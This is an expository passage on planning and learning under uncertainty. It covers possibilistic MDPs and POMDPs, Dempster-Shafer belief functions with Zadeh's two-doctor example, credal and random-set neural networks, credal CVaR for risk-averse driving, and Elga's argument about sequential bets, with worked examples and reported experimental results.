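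Da Costa Pereira and colleagues found another shortcut for plans that the agent carries out without observing anything on the way. They look for plans that reach a goal with more than a chosen degree of necessity. If that degree is 0.5, a planner can ignore every effect with a possibility below 0.5 and find a plan that works whichever of the other effects occur. The cautious criterion therefore separates outcomes implausible enough to ignore from those in which the plan must still succeed, and the chosen degree of necessity sets the threshold.

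Long-running problems need care because possibilistic planning has no discount factor. Suppose a robot stands next to its goal and can either move there or stay put. Once the values have settled, both actions have the top value under the optimistic criterion, since a robot that stays can still move later. A planner that chooses between them arbitrarily might leave the robot there forever. Drougard and colleagues fixed this in 2013 by changing a state's recommended action only when its value rises, and they proved that the resulting policy is optimal. With 100 states and five degrees, the values settle within about 500 rounds. The proof covers only the optimistic criterion. They expected the pessimistic version to be harder, but a designer would want that version where mistakes are irreversible.

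### A finite set of beliefs

Even with two states, an ordinary POMDP has infinitely many possible beliefs. Sabbadin's *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (1999) showed that a possibilistic POMDP has finitely many if its degrees come from a finite scale, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, because min, max and 1 − x always return a degree on that scale. With k degrees and n states there are kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ beliefs, since at least one state must have degree 1. A planner can therefore treat each belief as a state of an ordinary possibilistic MDP and solve that MDP exactly.

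To update its belief, the agent gives each state the smaller of two degrees, how possible the state was and how possible the observation is in that state. It then raises the largest result to 1. Suppose the robot in the corridor knows nothing about the obstacle, and its sensor gives a wrong reading with possibility 0.25. After one "blocked" reading, "blocked" has degree 1 and "clear" has degree 0.25. A second "blocked" reading changes nothing, because the minimum of 0.25 and 0.25 is 0.25.

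Evidence of equal quality therefore doesn't accumulate. After ten "blocked" readings, a single "clear" reading leaves both states with a degree of 0.25, which rescaling raises to 1, so the robot is back to complete ignorance. A Bayesian robot with an 80% accurate sensor would still put the odds of an obstacle above 200,000 to 1. Throwing away this evidence is a serious mistake if the sensor's errors are independent, but if they have a common cause, such as a shadow on the floor, the Bayesian robot is overconfident.

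With five degrees and 18 states, the number of possible beliefs is finite but about 3.7 trillion, which was too many to plan for even a 3 × 3 grid in the 2013 experiments. Drougard and colleagues made the problem manageable by separating what the robot can observe from what it can't. On that grid, the robot always observes which of the nine squares it is on and is unsure only which of two targets is the right one. Nine squares and nine possible beliefs about the targets give the planner 81 combinations to consider.

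### Drougard's experiments

Drougard and colleagues used this method to compare possibilistic and probabilistic planning for a robot on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot started in one corner, with targets in the two neighbouring corners. One target was A and the other B, and the robot had to reach A as quickly as possible. At each step it took pictures of both targets, and image-processing software labelled them. The robot earned 100 minus the number of steps.

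The probabilistic planner assumed that the software grew less accurate with distance but was right more than half the time at any distance. Its formula gives an accuracy of about 70% from the starting corner. In the simulations, however, the software was wrong more often than right beyond four squares. The possibilistic planner assumed only that mistakes became more possible with distance. Over 10,000 simulations, the modeling error reduced the probabilistic planner's performance more than the possibilistic planner's. The possibilistic planner also earned more when both started with a strong belief in the wrong target and the distant readings were wrong 80% of the time.

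The difference came from the belief update. The probabilistic robot walked towards the wrong target, detected the error when it got close, and turned round. It then had to cross the middle of the grid, where a series of bad readings changed its belief again. The possibilistic robot ignored distant readings once it had a better one from nearby.

This shows that an update based on ranks can protect an agent from a badly wrong sensor model, but not that a probabilistic update couldn't. The probabilistic planner had fixed accuracies that were wrong, while the possibilistic planner's assumption about distance was correct. A fairer comparison would have used a Bayesian planner that treated the software's long-range accuracy as uncertain and could learn it from readings taken nearby. Drougard and colleagues planned to compare their method with POMDPs that use sets of probabilities, but this experiment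 did not include any.

A year later, Drougard, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Possibilistic Planning Using Decision Diagrams*, tested whether possibilistic planning could reduce computation. Their planner, PPUDD, stores values in decision diagrams, graphs that merge identical parts of a table. Adding and multiplying probabilities keeps creating new numbers, so few parts match. Possibilistic planning uses min and max instead, which only return degrees already on the scale, so the diagrams stay smaller.

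In one test, a robot crossed a grid where it might suddenly disappear. SPUDD, a probabilistic planner that also uses decision diagrams, ran out of memory from the sixth problem onwards. PPUDD was many orders of magnitude faster, but its results depended on how the team turned probabilities into possibilities. When they made disappearing fully possible, the robot reached the goal about as often with PPUDD as with SPUDD on the problems SPUDD could solve. When they instead gave degree 1 to the more likely outcome, the robot took shorter but more dangerous routes.

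The other test was RockSample, in which a rover checks rocks with a noisy sensor and collects the good ones. Two probabilistic planners, symbolic HSVI and APPL, ran out of memory at the seventh and eighth problems. When APPL had only as much computing time as PPUDD needed, PPUDD's policies earned higher rewards.

Drougard and colleagues scored all these policies using the original probabilities, which were available to the probabilistic planners. The 2014 results are therefore evidence that possibility theory can approximate a known model with little computation, but not that it represents ignorance well. The rival planners dated from 1999 to 2010, so the comparison also doesn't show how possibilistic planning would perform against current methods.

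### Learning with possibilities

Recent research has applied possibility theory more to learning than to planning. Hieu and colleagues proved possibilistic counterparts of the law of large numbers, the central limit theorem and a standard theorem about the shape of a Bayesian posterior after many observations. These results show that an agent can replace sums with maximums and keep much of ordinary statistics.

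Machine learning researchers have made the same replacement. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) adapts variational inference, a common way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) defines a possibility function over a neural network's parameters and gives each prediction the degree of the most plausible parameters that would produce it. This is meant to detect when a network is overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, with less computation than full Bayesian inference. *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) trains networks on uncertain labels. For example, an annotator might label a picture as most plausibly a wolf but possibly a dog. The method turns this ranking into a set of acceptable probabilities and trains the network towards the nearest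 one.

An agent also has to decide what information to gather. *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) uses possibility theory to choose which data to request next. *Redesigning the ensemble Kalman filter with a dedicated model of epistemic uncertainty* (2024) uses it to track a changing state.

Combining these parts into an agent that learns transitions, explores and plans is a further task. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a similar gap for intervals and other sets in reinforcement learning, where researchers have studied uncertain transitions but lack comprehensive methods for uncertain observations and rewards. Learning possibilistic rules from examples is also at an early stage, with few earlier attempts, according to *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under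 Stable Models* (2025).

### When one bad outcome hides the rest

The tray example has a flaw, because the pessimistic utility of the whole plan is the same whether the robot plans to wait or squeeze past. Going through the kitchen is worth 0.5 if the robot plans to wait for people to move. It is also worth 0.5 if the robot plans to squeeze past them, because a dropped tray then has possibility 0.5 and scores max(1 − 0.5, 0) = 0.5. A planner that works backwards still chooses to wait.

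Taking a min or max keeps one number and discards the others, so two plans can tie even if one is at least as good in every case and better in some. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016) call this the drowning effect in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, and they break the ties using the discarded numbers. For each possible course of events, the planner lists the utility of the outcome and 1 minus the possibility of each step, in descending order. It then compares the plans' worst lists entry by entry, moving on to the next-worst lists if those are identical.

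In the tray example, the worst course of events under the waiting plan is finding somebody in the way and arriving late, which has the list 0.5, 0.5, 0. The worst under the squeezing plan is dropping the tray, which has the list 0.5, 0.25, 0. The first entries are equal, but waiting is better on the second.

Ben Amor and colleagues prove that this ranking never contradicts the pessimistic utility and that it always prefers a plan that is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree, though the tree can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They also show that the refined rule matches expected utility with infinitesimal probabilities and utilities. A defender of single probabilities might cite this result, since it makes the refined rule an extreme kind of expected utility, but in practice the designer still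 supplies only ranks.

Breaking ties does not help with risks that build up over time. If a machine may break at each step with possibility 0.25, the possibility that it ever breaks stays 0.25 whether it runs for one step or a thousand. With a 1% probability of breaking at each step, it would have a 63% probability of breaking within 100 steps. A cautious possibilistic planner values the run at 0.75 however long it lasts, and so prefers it to a certain outcome worth 0.7. The designer could assign a higher possibility of failure to a long run, but choosing that degree requires knowing roughly how fast the risk grows, and possibility theory was meant to work without such quantitative knowledge.

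### Comparing plausibility with preference

The pessimistic rule needs possibility and utility to share a scale, because ranking possibilities and outcomes separately doesn't settle which action it chooses. In the earlier example, a was worth 0.75 and b was worth 0.5. If the designer had given b's outcome a utility of 0.8, that outcome would still have ranked between the worst and the perfect outcome, but the agent would have chosen b. Setting b at 0.5 means treating it as being as good as a gamble whose worst outcome has possibility 0.5.

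People may find such comparisons easier than naming probabilities, and with only four or five levels they have few to make. But the comparisons require judgements about how much risk to accept as well as what is plausible.

When nobody can compare degrees of possibility with degrees of preference, an agent can instead use likely dominance, which Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012) describe in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*. One version prefers the action that is more certain to do at least as well as the other. Action a does at least as well as b unless a's worst outcome occurs, which has possibility 0.25, so the necessity that a does at least as well is 0.75. Action b does worse than a if a's perfect outcome occurs, which is fully possible, so the necessity that b does at least as well is 0. The agent therefore chooses a, no matter where b's outcome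 lies between worst and perfect.

The rule still chooses action a when the possibility of the worst outcome is 0.75, because 0.25 is more than 0. It ignores how bad that outcome is, so it is poorly suited to preventing disasters. It can also fail to rank actions consistently, since an agent may be indifferent between a first and a second action, and between the second and a third, but prefer the first to the third.

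### Numerical rewards and hard searches

Sometimes the utilities are real quantities, such as money, and only the uncertainty is possibilistic. A designer can then use a Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected utility that Fargier and colleagues write as

Ch = Σᵢ (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁) × N(utility is at least uᵢ)

where the utilities run from lowest to highest and u₀ is 0. Unlike the pessimistic utility, it lets gains in one place make up for losses in another. In terms of credal sets, it is the lower expectation over the set that the possibility distribution defines.

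Working backwards can fail with this criterion. Suppose a robot will end up in one of two rooms, both fully possible. In the left room it can take a guaranteed 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with possibility 1 and nothing with possibility 0.6. In the right room it can only take the gamble. The gamble is worth 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4, so a planner that considers the left room by itself takes the guaranteed 5.

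Taking the 5 in the left room is the wrong choice for the plan as a whole. If the robot takes it, the outcomes 10 and 5 are fully possible and 0 has possibility 0.6. The necessity of getting at least 5 is 0.4 and that of getting 10 is 0, so the plan is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2. If the robot gambles in both rooms, the plan is worth 4. The right room already makes a payoff of 0 possible to degree 0.6, so adding a second way to get 0 does not lower the plan's value, but taking the certain 5 does.

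A planner therefore cannot, in general, find the best choice in each room and combine the results. Fargier and colleagues prove that finding the best strategy under possibilistic Choquet criteria is NP-hard, whereas under the pessimistic and optimistic utilities it can be found in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The designer could apply the Choquet integral again at every step, much as Wang and Zhou did with CVaR, but the planner would then optimise a different objective.

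## Belief functions and neural networks that output sets

Dempster and Shafer's belief functions can distinguish a fair coin from one whose bias is unknown, and can exactly represent a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6. Possibility theory alone can do neither. Researchers have trained neural networks to output belief functions and other sets of distributions, and have tested them against networks that output ordinary probabilities.

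### Mass, belief and plausibility

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a die whose faces 1 and 2 are covered up. The die still lands on each face with probability 1/6, but a third of the time an observer learns only that the result was 1 or 2. The observer's evidence therefore has a mass of 1/6 on each of the other four faces and 1/3 on the set {1, 2}. In general, a mass function m gives sets of outcomes non-negative numbers that add up to 1. An event A then has two degrees:

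Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over the sets B that lie inside A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over the sets B that overlap A

The belief Bel(A) is the total evidence that implies A, and the plausibility Pl(A) is the total evidence compatible with A. Face 1 has belief 0 and plausibility 1/3, while "1 or 2" has belief and plausibility 1/3.

If all the mass is on single outcomes, belief and plausibility are equal and the result is an ordinary probability distribution. A fair coin has a mass of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, while a coin nobody knows anything about has a mass of 1 on the set {heads, tails}. The forecaster's range for rain becomes a mass of 0.3 on rain, 0.4 on dry and 0.3 on the set {rain, dry}.

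Every belief function defines a credal set, which contains the probability distributions that give each event a probability at least as high as its belief. Possibility distributions are the special case in which the sets that carry mass are nested. Some credal sets have no matching belief function, such as the set of distributions in which the pump is at least as likely to leak as to jam.

### Combining evidence

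Denœux (2020) describes how to assign masses by comparing a piece of evidence to a message whose meaning depends on chance. Suppose a robot meets something in a corridor that is a person, a dog or a box, and its heat sensor reports something warm. The sensor works with probability 0.6, and its report is uninformative if it is broken, so the report puts a mass of 0.6 on {person, dog} and 0.4 on {person, dog, box}. A camera puts 0.5 on {person, box}, 0.2 on {box} and 0.3 on {person, dog, box}.

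Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the outcomes that both sets share:

| | Camera: person or box (0.5) | Camera: box (0.2) | Camera: anything (0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat sensor: person or dog (0.6) | person, 0.30 | contradiction, 0.12 | person or dog, 0.18 |
| Heat sensor: anything (0.4) | person or box, 0.20 | box, 0.08 | anything, 0.12 |

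A warm object cannot be a box, so the robot drops the 0.12 and divides the other masses by 0.88 so that they add up to 1. A person then has belief 0.34 and plausibility 0.91, a box 0.09 and 0.45, and a dog 0 and 0.34.

The sources can be combined in any order, and Bayes' rule is a special case. But the sources must be independent. If someone entered the heat sensor's report twice by mistake, the belief in "person or dog" from that sensor would rise from 0.6 to 0.84.

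### Zadeh's two doctors

Zadeh criticised the step that removes contradictions. In his example, two equally reliable doctors examine a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and rescaling raises the product of their masses for it from 0.0001 to 1. The combined evidence therefore makes a tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out that the result is the same however small the two tumour masses are, as long as they are positive.

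Ordinary probability has the same problem. Multiplying the doctors' probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling also gives a tumour 100%, because each doctor gave the other's preferred diagnosis zero probability. A tumour is the only diagnosis left if the doctors are infallible, but if they can be wrong, the masses are wrong too. If each doctor has a 1% chance of being unreliable, 1% of each doctor's mass moves to "any of the three", and the combined masses become 0.49 for meningitis, 0.49 for concussion and 0.015 for a tumour. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which also makes the doctors slightly unreliable, gives odds of 50 to 1 for meningitis or concussion against a tumour.

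Critics were not satisfied. *DSmT* objects that such a reply, which Rolf Haenni made in 2005, solves a modified example and leaves the original one open. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that no theory tells an agent beforehand how much conflict is too much. These critics prefer rules that keep the conflicting mass. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several rules on a version of the example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1:

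| Diagnosis | Dempster | Yager | Dubois and Prade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumour | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Meningitis or concussion | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Meningitis or tumour | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Concussion or tumour | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Any of the three | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

The alternatives look more sensible here, but their results can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose two doctors are certain of meningitis and one is certain of concussion. If an agent using Yager's rule first combines two conflicting opinions, it gets complete ignorance, and adding the remaining opinion makes it certain of meningitis. If it first combines the two opinions that agree, it ends in complete ignorance.

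*General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes Philippe Smets's proposal to leave the conflicting mass on the empty set. In Zadeh's example the empty set then gets 0.9999, a warning that the true diagnosis may not be on the list. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, justify this version by a principle of least commitment, under which an agent should not believe more than its evidence requires. Zadeh's example is therefore weak evidence against belief functions in general, but a good reason for an agent to record the amount of conflict before rescaling removes it.

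### From belief to bets

Smets also proposed that agents hold and combine belief functions but convert them to probabilities when they have to act. The result is the pignistic probability, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. It splits each mass evenly among the members of its set:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A| over the sets A that contain x

where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. The robot's probabilities come to 0.60 for a person, 0.25 for a box and 0.15 for a dog. Bets that follow these probabilities cannot form a Dutch book, at least if the agent makes them all at one time.

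The even split brings back the principle of indifference and its problems. A robot with no evidence assigns a probability of 1/3 to a person, but if its designer lists large and small boxes separately, the probability drops to 1/4. The conversion also removes Ellsberg's pattern. In his urn, red has a mass of 1/3 and {black, yellow} has a mass of 2/3, so each colour gets a pignistic probability of 1/3 and the agent is indifferent between betting on red and on black. Smets's agent stores and combines evidence differently from a Bayesian, but it also chooses by maximising expected utility. An agent that wants to avoid unknown odds can apply maximin to the credal set instead.

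### Networks that output more than one distribution

An image classifier normally gives each picture one probability per class. It might give "cat" 0.5 because the picture is blurred, or because it shows something unlike anything in the training data. Researchers have several ways to get a set of distributions instead:

- In an ensemble, they train several networks from different random starting points and take the lowest and highest probability for each class. If three networks give "cat" 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, its range is 0.2 to 0.6.
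- With sets of priors, they train Bayesian neural networks, which have a distribution over their internal parameters, under different priors and combine the predictions.
- With likelihood cuts, they keep every model that explains the training data at least some fraction α as well as the best one.

Disagreement within an ensemble can be a poor measure of ignorance. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that this disagreement mostly reflects the networks' random starting points. They train each network to assume a different amount of change between the training data and future data, and report better results than other credal methods. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes Kirsch's 2025 finding that an ensemble of large models can also behave as if it had far fewer members.

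In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method of varying the assumed difference and compared it with plain ensemble intervals. On four tests of recognising unfamiliar pictures, the two methods scored within 0.001 of each other, even though the first uses more elaborate training.

### A random-set network step by step

Manchingal and colleagues train one network to output a belief function. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it works as follows:

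1. Ten classes form 1,023 non-empty sets, too many to learn well. The researchers take features from an ordinary trained network, fit a cluster to each class and keep the 20 sets of classes whose clusters overlap most. With the ten single classes, this makes 30 outputs.
2. For each training picture, the target is 1 for every set that contains the true class and 0 for the rest. For a cat, both "cat" and "cat or dog" have a target of 1.
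3. Training reduces the error on every output, with penalties for negative masses and for masses that add up to more than 1.
4. For a new picture, a program recovers the masses by subtraction. If "cat" has belief 0.5, "dog" 0.1 and "cat or dog" 0.9, the pair has a mass of 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3. The program sets any negative masses to zero and can give what is left, here 0.1, to the set of all ten classes.
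5. The pignistic probabilities give the prediction. "Cat" gets 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.66, and its probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

The network classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 92.7% for an ensemble of five networks and 92.1% for a single ordinary network. Manchingal and colleagues also mixed in pictures from other collections to test whether the network recognised them as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing.

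| Familiar and unfamiliar pictures | Random-set network | Ensemble of five | Bayesian network (LB-BNN) | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN) | 94.9% | 93.8% | 88.1% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and Intel Image | 97.4% | 94.3% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-O | 60.4% | 55.4% | 41.1% | 54.3% |

These are good results, and the network needs only one pass per picture. But the uncertainty score used to obtain them comes from a single distribution: it is the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Learning about sets may have improved that distribution, but the results do not show that an agent gains anything by keeping the whole set. The width of the credal set separated CIFAR-10 (0.007 on average) from house numbers (0.26), but barely separated ImageNet (0.24) from ImageNet-O (0.27).

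The meaning of the width is also unclear. If 60% of pictures like a certain one show cats and 40% show dogs, the main training error is smallest when the outputs are 0.6 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat or dog", which leaves no mass on the pair. A perfectly trained network would therefore output ordinary probabilities. Mass on larger sets comes from imperfect training. Training may well be worse on unfamiliar pictures, but the mass does not directly measure how much evidence the network had. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) extends the method to language models and to classifying weather for autonomous racing.

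### Do ensembles already contain this information?

A sceptic can point out that an ensemble's predictions are already a distribution over distributions, with equal weight on each member, so turning them into intervals adds no information and removes some. Suppose five networks put the probability of a class at 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and five others put it at 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Both groups produce the interval 0.1 to 0.9, although the networks in the second group disagree much more.

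Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this objection directly. They took predictions from six kinds of ensemble and Bayesian network and treated the same predictions once as an equally weighted distribution and once as a credal set. For each version they tried three measures of uncertainty, over ten runs. One task was to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The other was to abstain on the most uncertain cases, and its score is the average accuracy on the remaining cases as the network abstains more and more often. The table gives two measures for each version:

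| Task | Distribution: Wasserstein distance | Distribution: mutual information | Set: generalised Hartley | Set: entropy difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstaining, CIFAR-10 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.982 | 0.976 |
| Abstaining, tissue scans from new hospitals | 0.968 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.817 | 0.766 | 0.830 | 0.780 |
| Ships and ships from other sources | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.852 |

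For abstaining, the best measures of each kind were practically equal. For unfamiliar inputs, the best set-based measure was slightly but consistently better. In both tasks, the choice of measure mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution. The leading set-based measure multiplies the mass on each set by the logarithm of the set's size. This requires going through every subset of the classes, which is impractical when there are many classes.

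The sceptic is therefore mostly right about credal sets made from ensembles. A set could still help if it drew on information that an ensemble never receives. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, look for such information in the labels. If ten people all label one picture "cat" but split six to four in favour of "cat" on another, majority voting gives both pictures the same label, and no ensemble trained on those labels can recover the disagreement. Wang and Chau replace the second label with the set of all distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.6. They train a network with two sets of outputs, one for the least favourable distribution in the set and one for the most favourable, and use the gap between them as the uncertainty score. They report a good balance of accuracy, calibration and abstention. However, an ordinary network could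 also learn to predict 0.6 and 0.4 from the votes, and the credal label discards how the other four people voted.

### Counting similar cases

Löhr and colleagues get their sets from the training examples that resemble each new input. Their October 2026 method needs only one trained network:

1. Store the network's internal representation of every training example.
2. For a new input, find the 200 most similar examples and give each a weight between 0 and 1 according to its similarity.
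3. Add up the weights for each class. These totals act as counts, and their sum e is the evidence about this input.
4. Divide each total by e to get a best estimate, then keep every distribution that explains the counts at least α times as well as that estimate.

If all the similar examples are healthy patients, the highest probability of illness in the set is 1 − α^(1/e). With α = 0.95, this is 0.5% when e is 10, 40% when e is 0.1 and 99% when e is 0.01. The set is therefore wider when the network was trained on few examples like the new case.

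The method beat six other credal methods at recognising unfamiliar pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, its AUROC was 0.931, against 0.918 for the best rivals. The gap was far larger for a network trained on blood cells and tested on eye scans, where the method scored 0.995 and the rivals scored between 0.06 and 0.34. The rivals were more uncertain about the familiar blood cells than about the eyes. Löhr and colleagues caution that uncertainty about a label is not the same as recognising that a picture comes from elsewhere. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) also describes a simpler approach that was not among the rivals. It fits a normal distribution to each class's internal representations and checks how well a new input matches.

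Löhr and colleagues combine the sets with CVaR to make decisions. They use held-out data to choose a threshold v that about a fraction τ of losses exceed. The agent picks the action whose expected loss above v is lowest in the worst case over the set. This rule reduces to ordinary CVaR when α is 1, because the set shrinks to the best estimate, and to maximin when τ is 1, because every loss counts.

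A test of the rule used simulated patients who were healthy or had flu or sepsis. The penalty was 20 for sending a septic patient home and 8 for putting a healthy one in intensive care. The training data contained only about 6 of the 120 septic patients with an unusual presentation. An ordinary network had an average penalty of 1.63, but its worst tenth of cases averaged 10.2. The credal method reduced the worst-tenth average to 6.7 and raised the overall average to 1.97. The same rule with ensemble intervals also reduced the worst penalties, but at about three times the average penalty, because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care. With 30 unusual cases in the training data, the ensemble version did slightly better than the credal method, 6.36 to 6.49.

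The advantage came from counting similar cases, which a Bayesian can also do. For a patient unlike anyone in the data, an agent might fall back on the overall frequencies of 55% healthy, 25% flu and 20% sepsis. The average loss in the worst tenth of outcomes (the CVaR) is then 20 if the patient goes home, 14 with flu treatment and 8 in intensive care, so an agent that minimizes CVaR under this single distribution also chooses intensive care.

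### The car and the unobserved crash

Löhr and colleagues' case study applies the rule to a sequence of decisions. A car has to cross a grid to reach a goal worth 40 points of reward, and it loses 1 point per step. The direct road takes 8 steps but passes through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives end in a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. The direct road has the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14, but its bad outcomes are much worse.

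The car plans from recorded data, with 1,000 observations of every safe cell but only k of each hazard cell, where k ranges from 1 to 50. Löhr and colleagues compared three planners over 150 datasets for each k, with 1,000 drives per dataset:

- A planner that maximised expected reward under the observed crash frequencies nearly always took the direct road and crashed in about 27% of drives.
- A planner that applied CVaR to the same frequencies drove into the hazard when k was small. If it had no record of a crash, it treated the chance of one as zero, so it saw no bad outcomes to avoid.
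- The credal planner never crashed. After one crash-free observation it allowed a crash probability of up to 85%, and after eight, up to 21%.

On a larger map, where the direct route had a 13.5% chance of a crash, the second planner took that route up to k = 67 and did not become safe until k = 167. The credal planner took the detour at every k.

This shows that caution about outcomes does not protect an agent that treats its estimates as the truth, but not that the agent needs a set. With a flat Beta(1,1) prior for each hazard cell, the probability of a crash in that cell after k crash-free observations is 1 / (k + 2). For the whole direct road, this gives 70% after one observation of each cell, 27% after eight and 13% after twenty. All of these exceed 10%, so the worst 10% of drives would all be crashes, and a Bayesian planner using CVaR would take the detour too. By the time it had enough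 crash-free observations to switch to the direct road, it would almost certainly have observed a crash. Löhr and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes that uses a posterior over models in this way, but did not include it in their driving experiment.

The credal planner needs no prior, but its designer has to choose α. Löhr and colleagues set it to 0.15 for driving and 0.95 for recognising unfamiliar pictures. At 0.95, eight crash-free observations would lower the upper bound on a cell's crash probability to 0.6%, and the same planner would drive straight through three such cells.

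## Whether plans stay consistent as information arrives

An agent that maximises expected utility under one distribution, and updates it by Bayes' rule, has no reason to abandon a plan when it receives news it had allowed for. The plan's expected value is an average of its values after each possible piece of news, so any change that would improve the plan after the news would also have improved it from the start. An agent that judges plans by the worst distribution in a set may have reason to change its plan, because the distribution that is worst for the whole plan may not be worst for the part that remains. Critics regard this as the main theoretical objection to using sets of distributions.

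### Elga's two bets

Suppose an agent will be offered two bets on tomorrow's weather, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

The agent knows that it will be offered both bets, cares only about money, and learns nothing about the weather between the two offers. Accepting both gives it $5 whatever happens, and refusing both gives it nothing.

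Suppose bet A wins $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does, while bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5. If the probability of rain is p, A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and B is worth 25p − 10. A is worth taking when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4, so an agent with a single probability always takes at least one. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga considers an agent whose probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.8, which makes A worth between −$5 and $12.50 and B between −$7.50 and $10. If the agent judges each bet by itself, E-admissibility and maximality allow it to refuse A, which loses money on average if p is 0.8, and then refuse B, which loses money on average if p is 0.1. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would give up a sure $5 in this way, and concludes that rational agents must have precise probabilities.

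Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. In one, the agent bets as if p were the midpoint of its range, 0.45, and so takes both bets. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent, and Elga asks why it should set an exact price when its evidence is too vague to set an exact probability. In another, each choice narrows the range, so that refusing A leaves only probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8 and makes B attractive. But refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather, and by the same rule an agent that put on a rain poncho would become confident of rain.

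The argument does not refute maximin, as Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A maximin agent that foresees its own choices can reason backwards from the second bet. If it refuses A, it will also refuse B, because B alone has a lowest expected value of −7.5, and it will end up with nothing. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because adding B raises the lowest expected value from −5 to a certain 5. It therefore accepts A. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a maximin agent with this foresight takes at least one of the bets whatever its range of probabilities.

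Under the more permissive rules, an agent that considers its later choice about B may still refuse both A and B. Suppose an agent using E-admissibility thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse B later. If p is 0.8, accepting A is worth 0 on average and refusing it is worth 5, so the agent may refuse A. It may then refuse B because its set of probabilities also includes one where p is 0.1. Chandler uses an example of this kind to show that the problem remains under E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance.

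### Choosing the sequence as a whole

The permissive rules give a better result if the agent applies them to complete plans. There are four:

| Plan | Value if p = 0.1 | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only A | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Accept only B | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three plans is best for some p in the range. The plan of refusing both is worse than accepting both under every distribution, so E-admissibility and maximality rule that plan out. The agent can pick any of the other plans, and then has to carry it out.

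Elga objects to the last step with the example of Sally, who has refused A and is now considering B. The payoffs and her beliefs about rain are the same as if she had only ever been offered B, when she would be free to refuse it. Since Sally cares only about money, Elga sees no reason for her to follow an earlier plan for its own sake.

This is reasonable to say about a person who reconsiders at every step, but it matters less for a machine that executes a policy its planner has already computed. The difficulty returns for robots that replan after every step, as many do to correct for errors. Such a robot could keep its old plan unless a new one is better under every distribution in its set. If it had planned to refuse A and accept B, then after refusing A it would still accept B, because refusing B is not better under every distribution.

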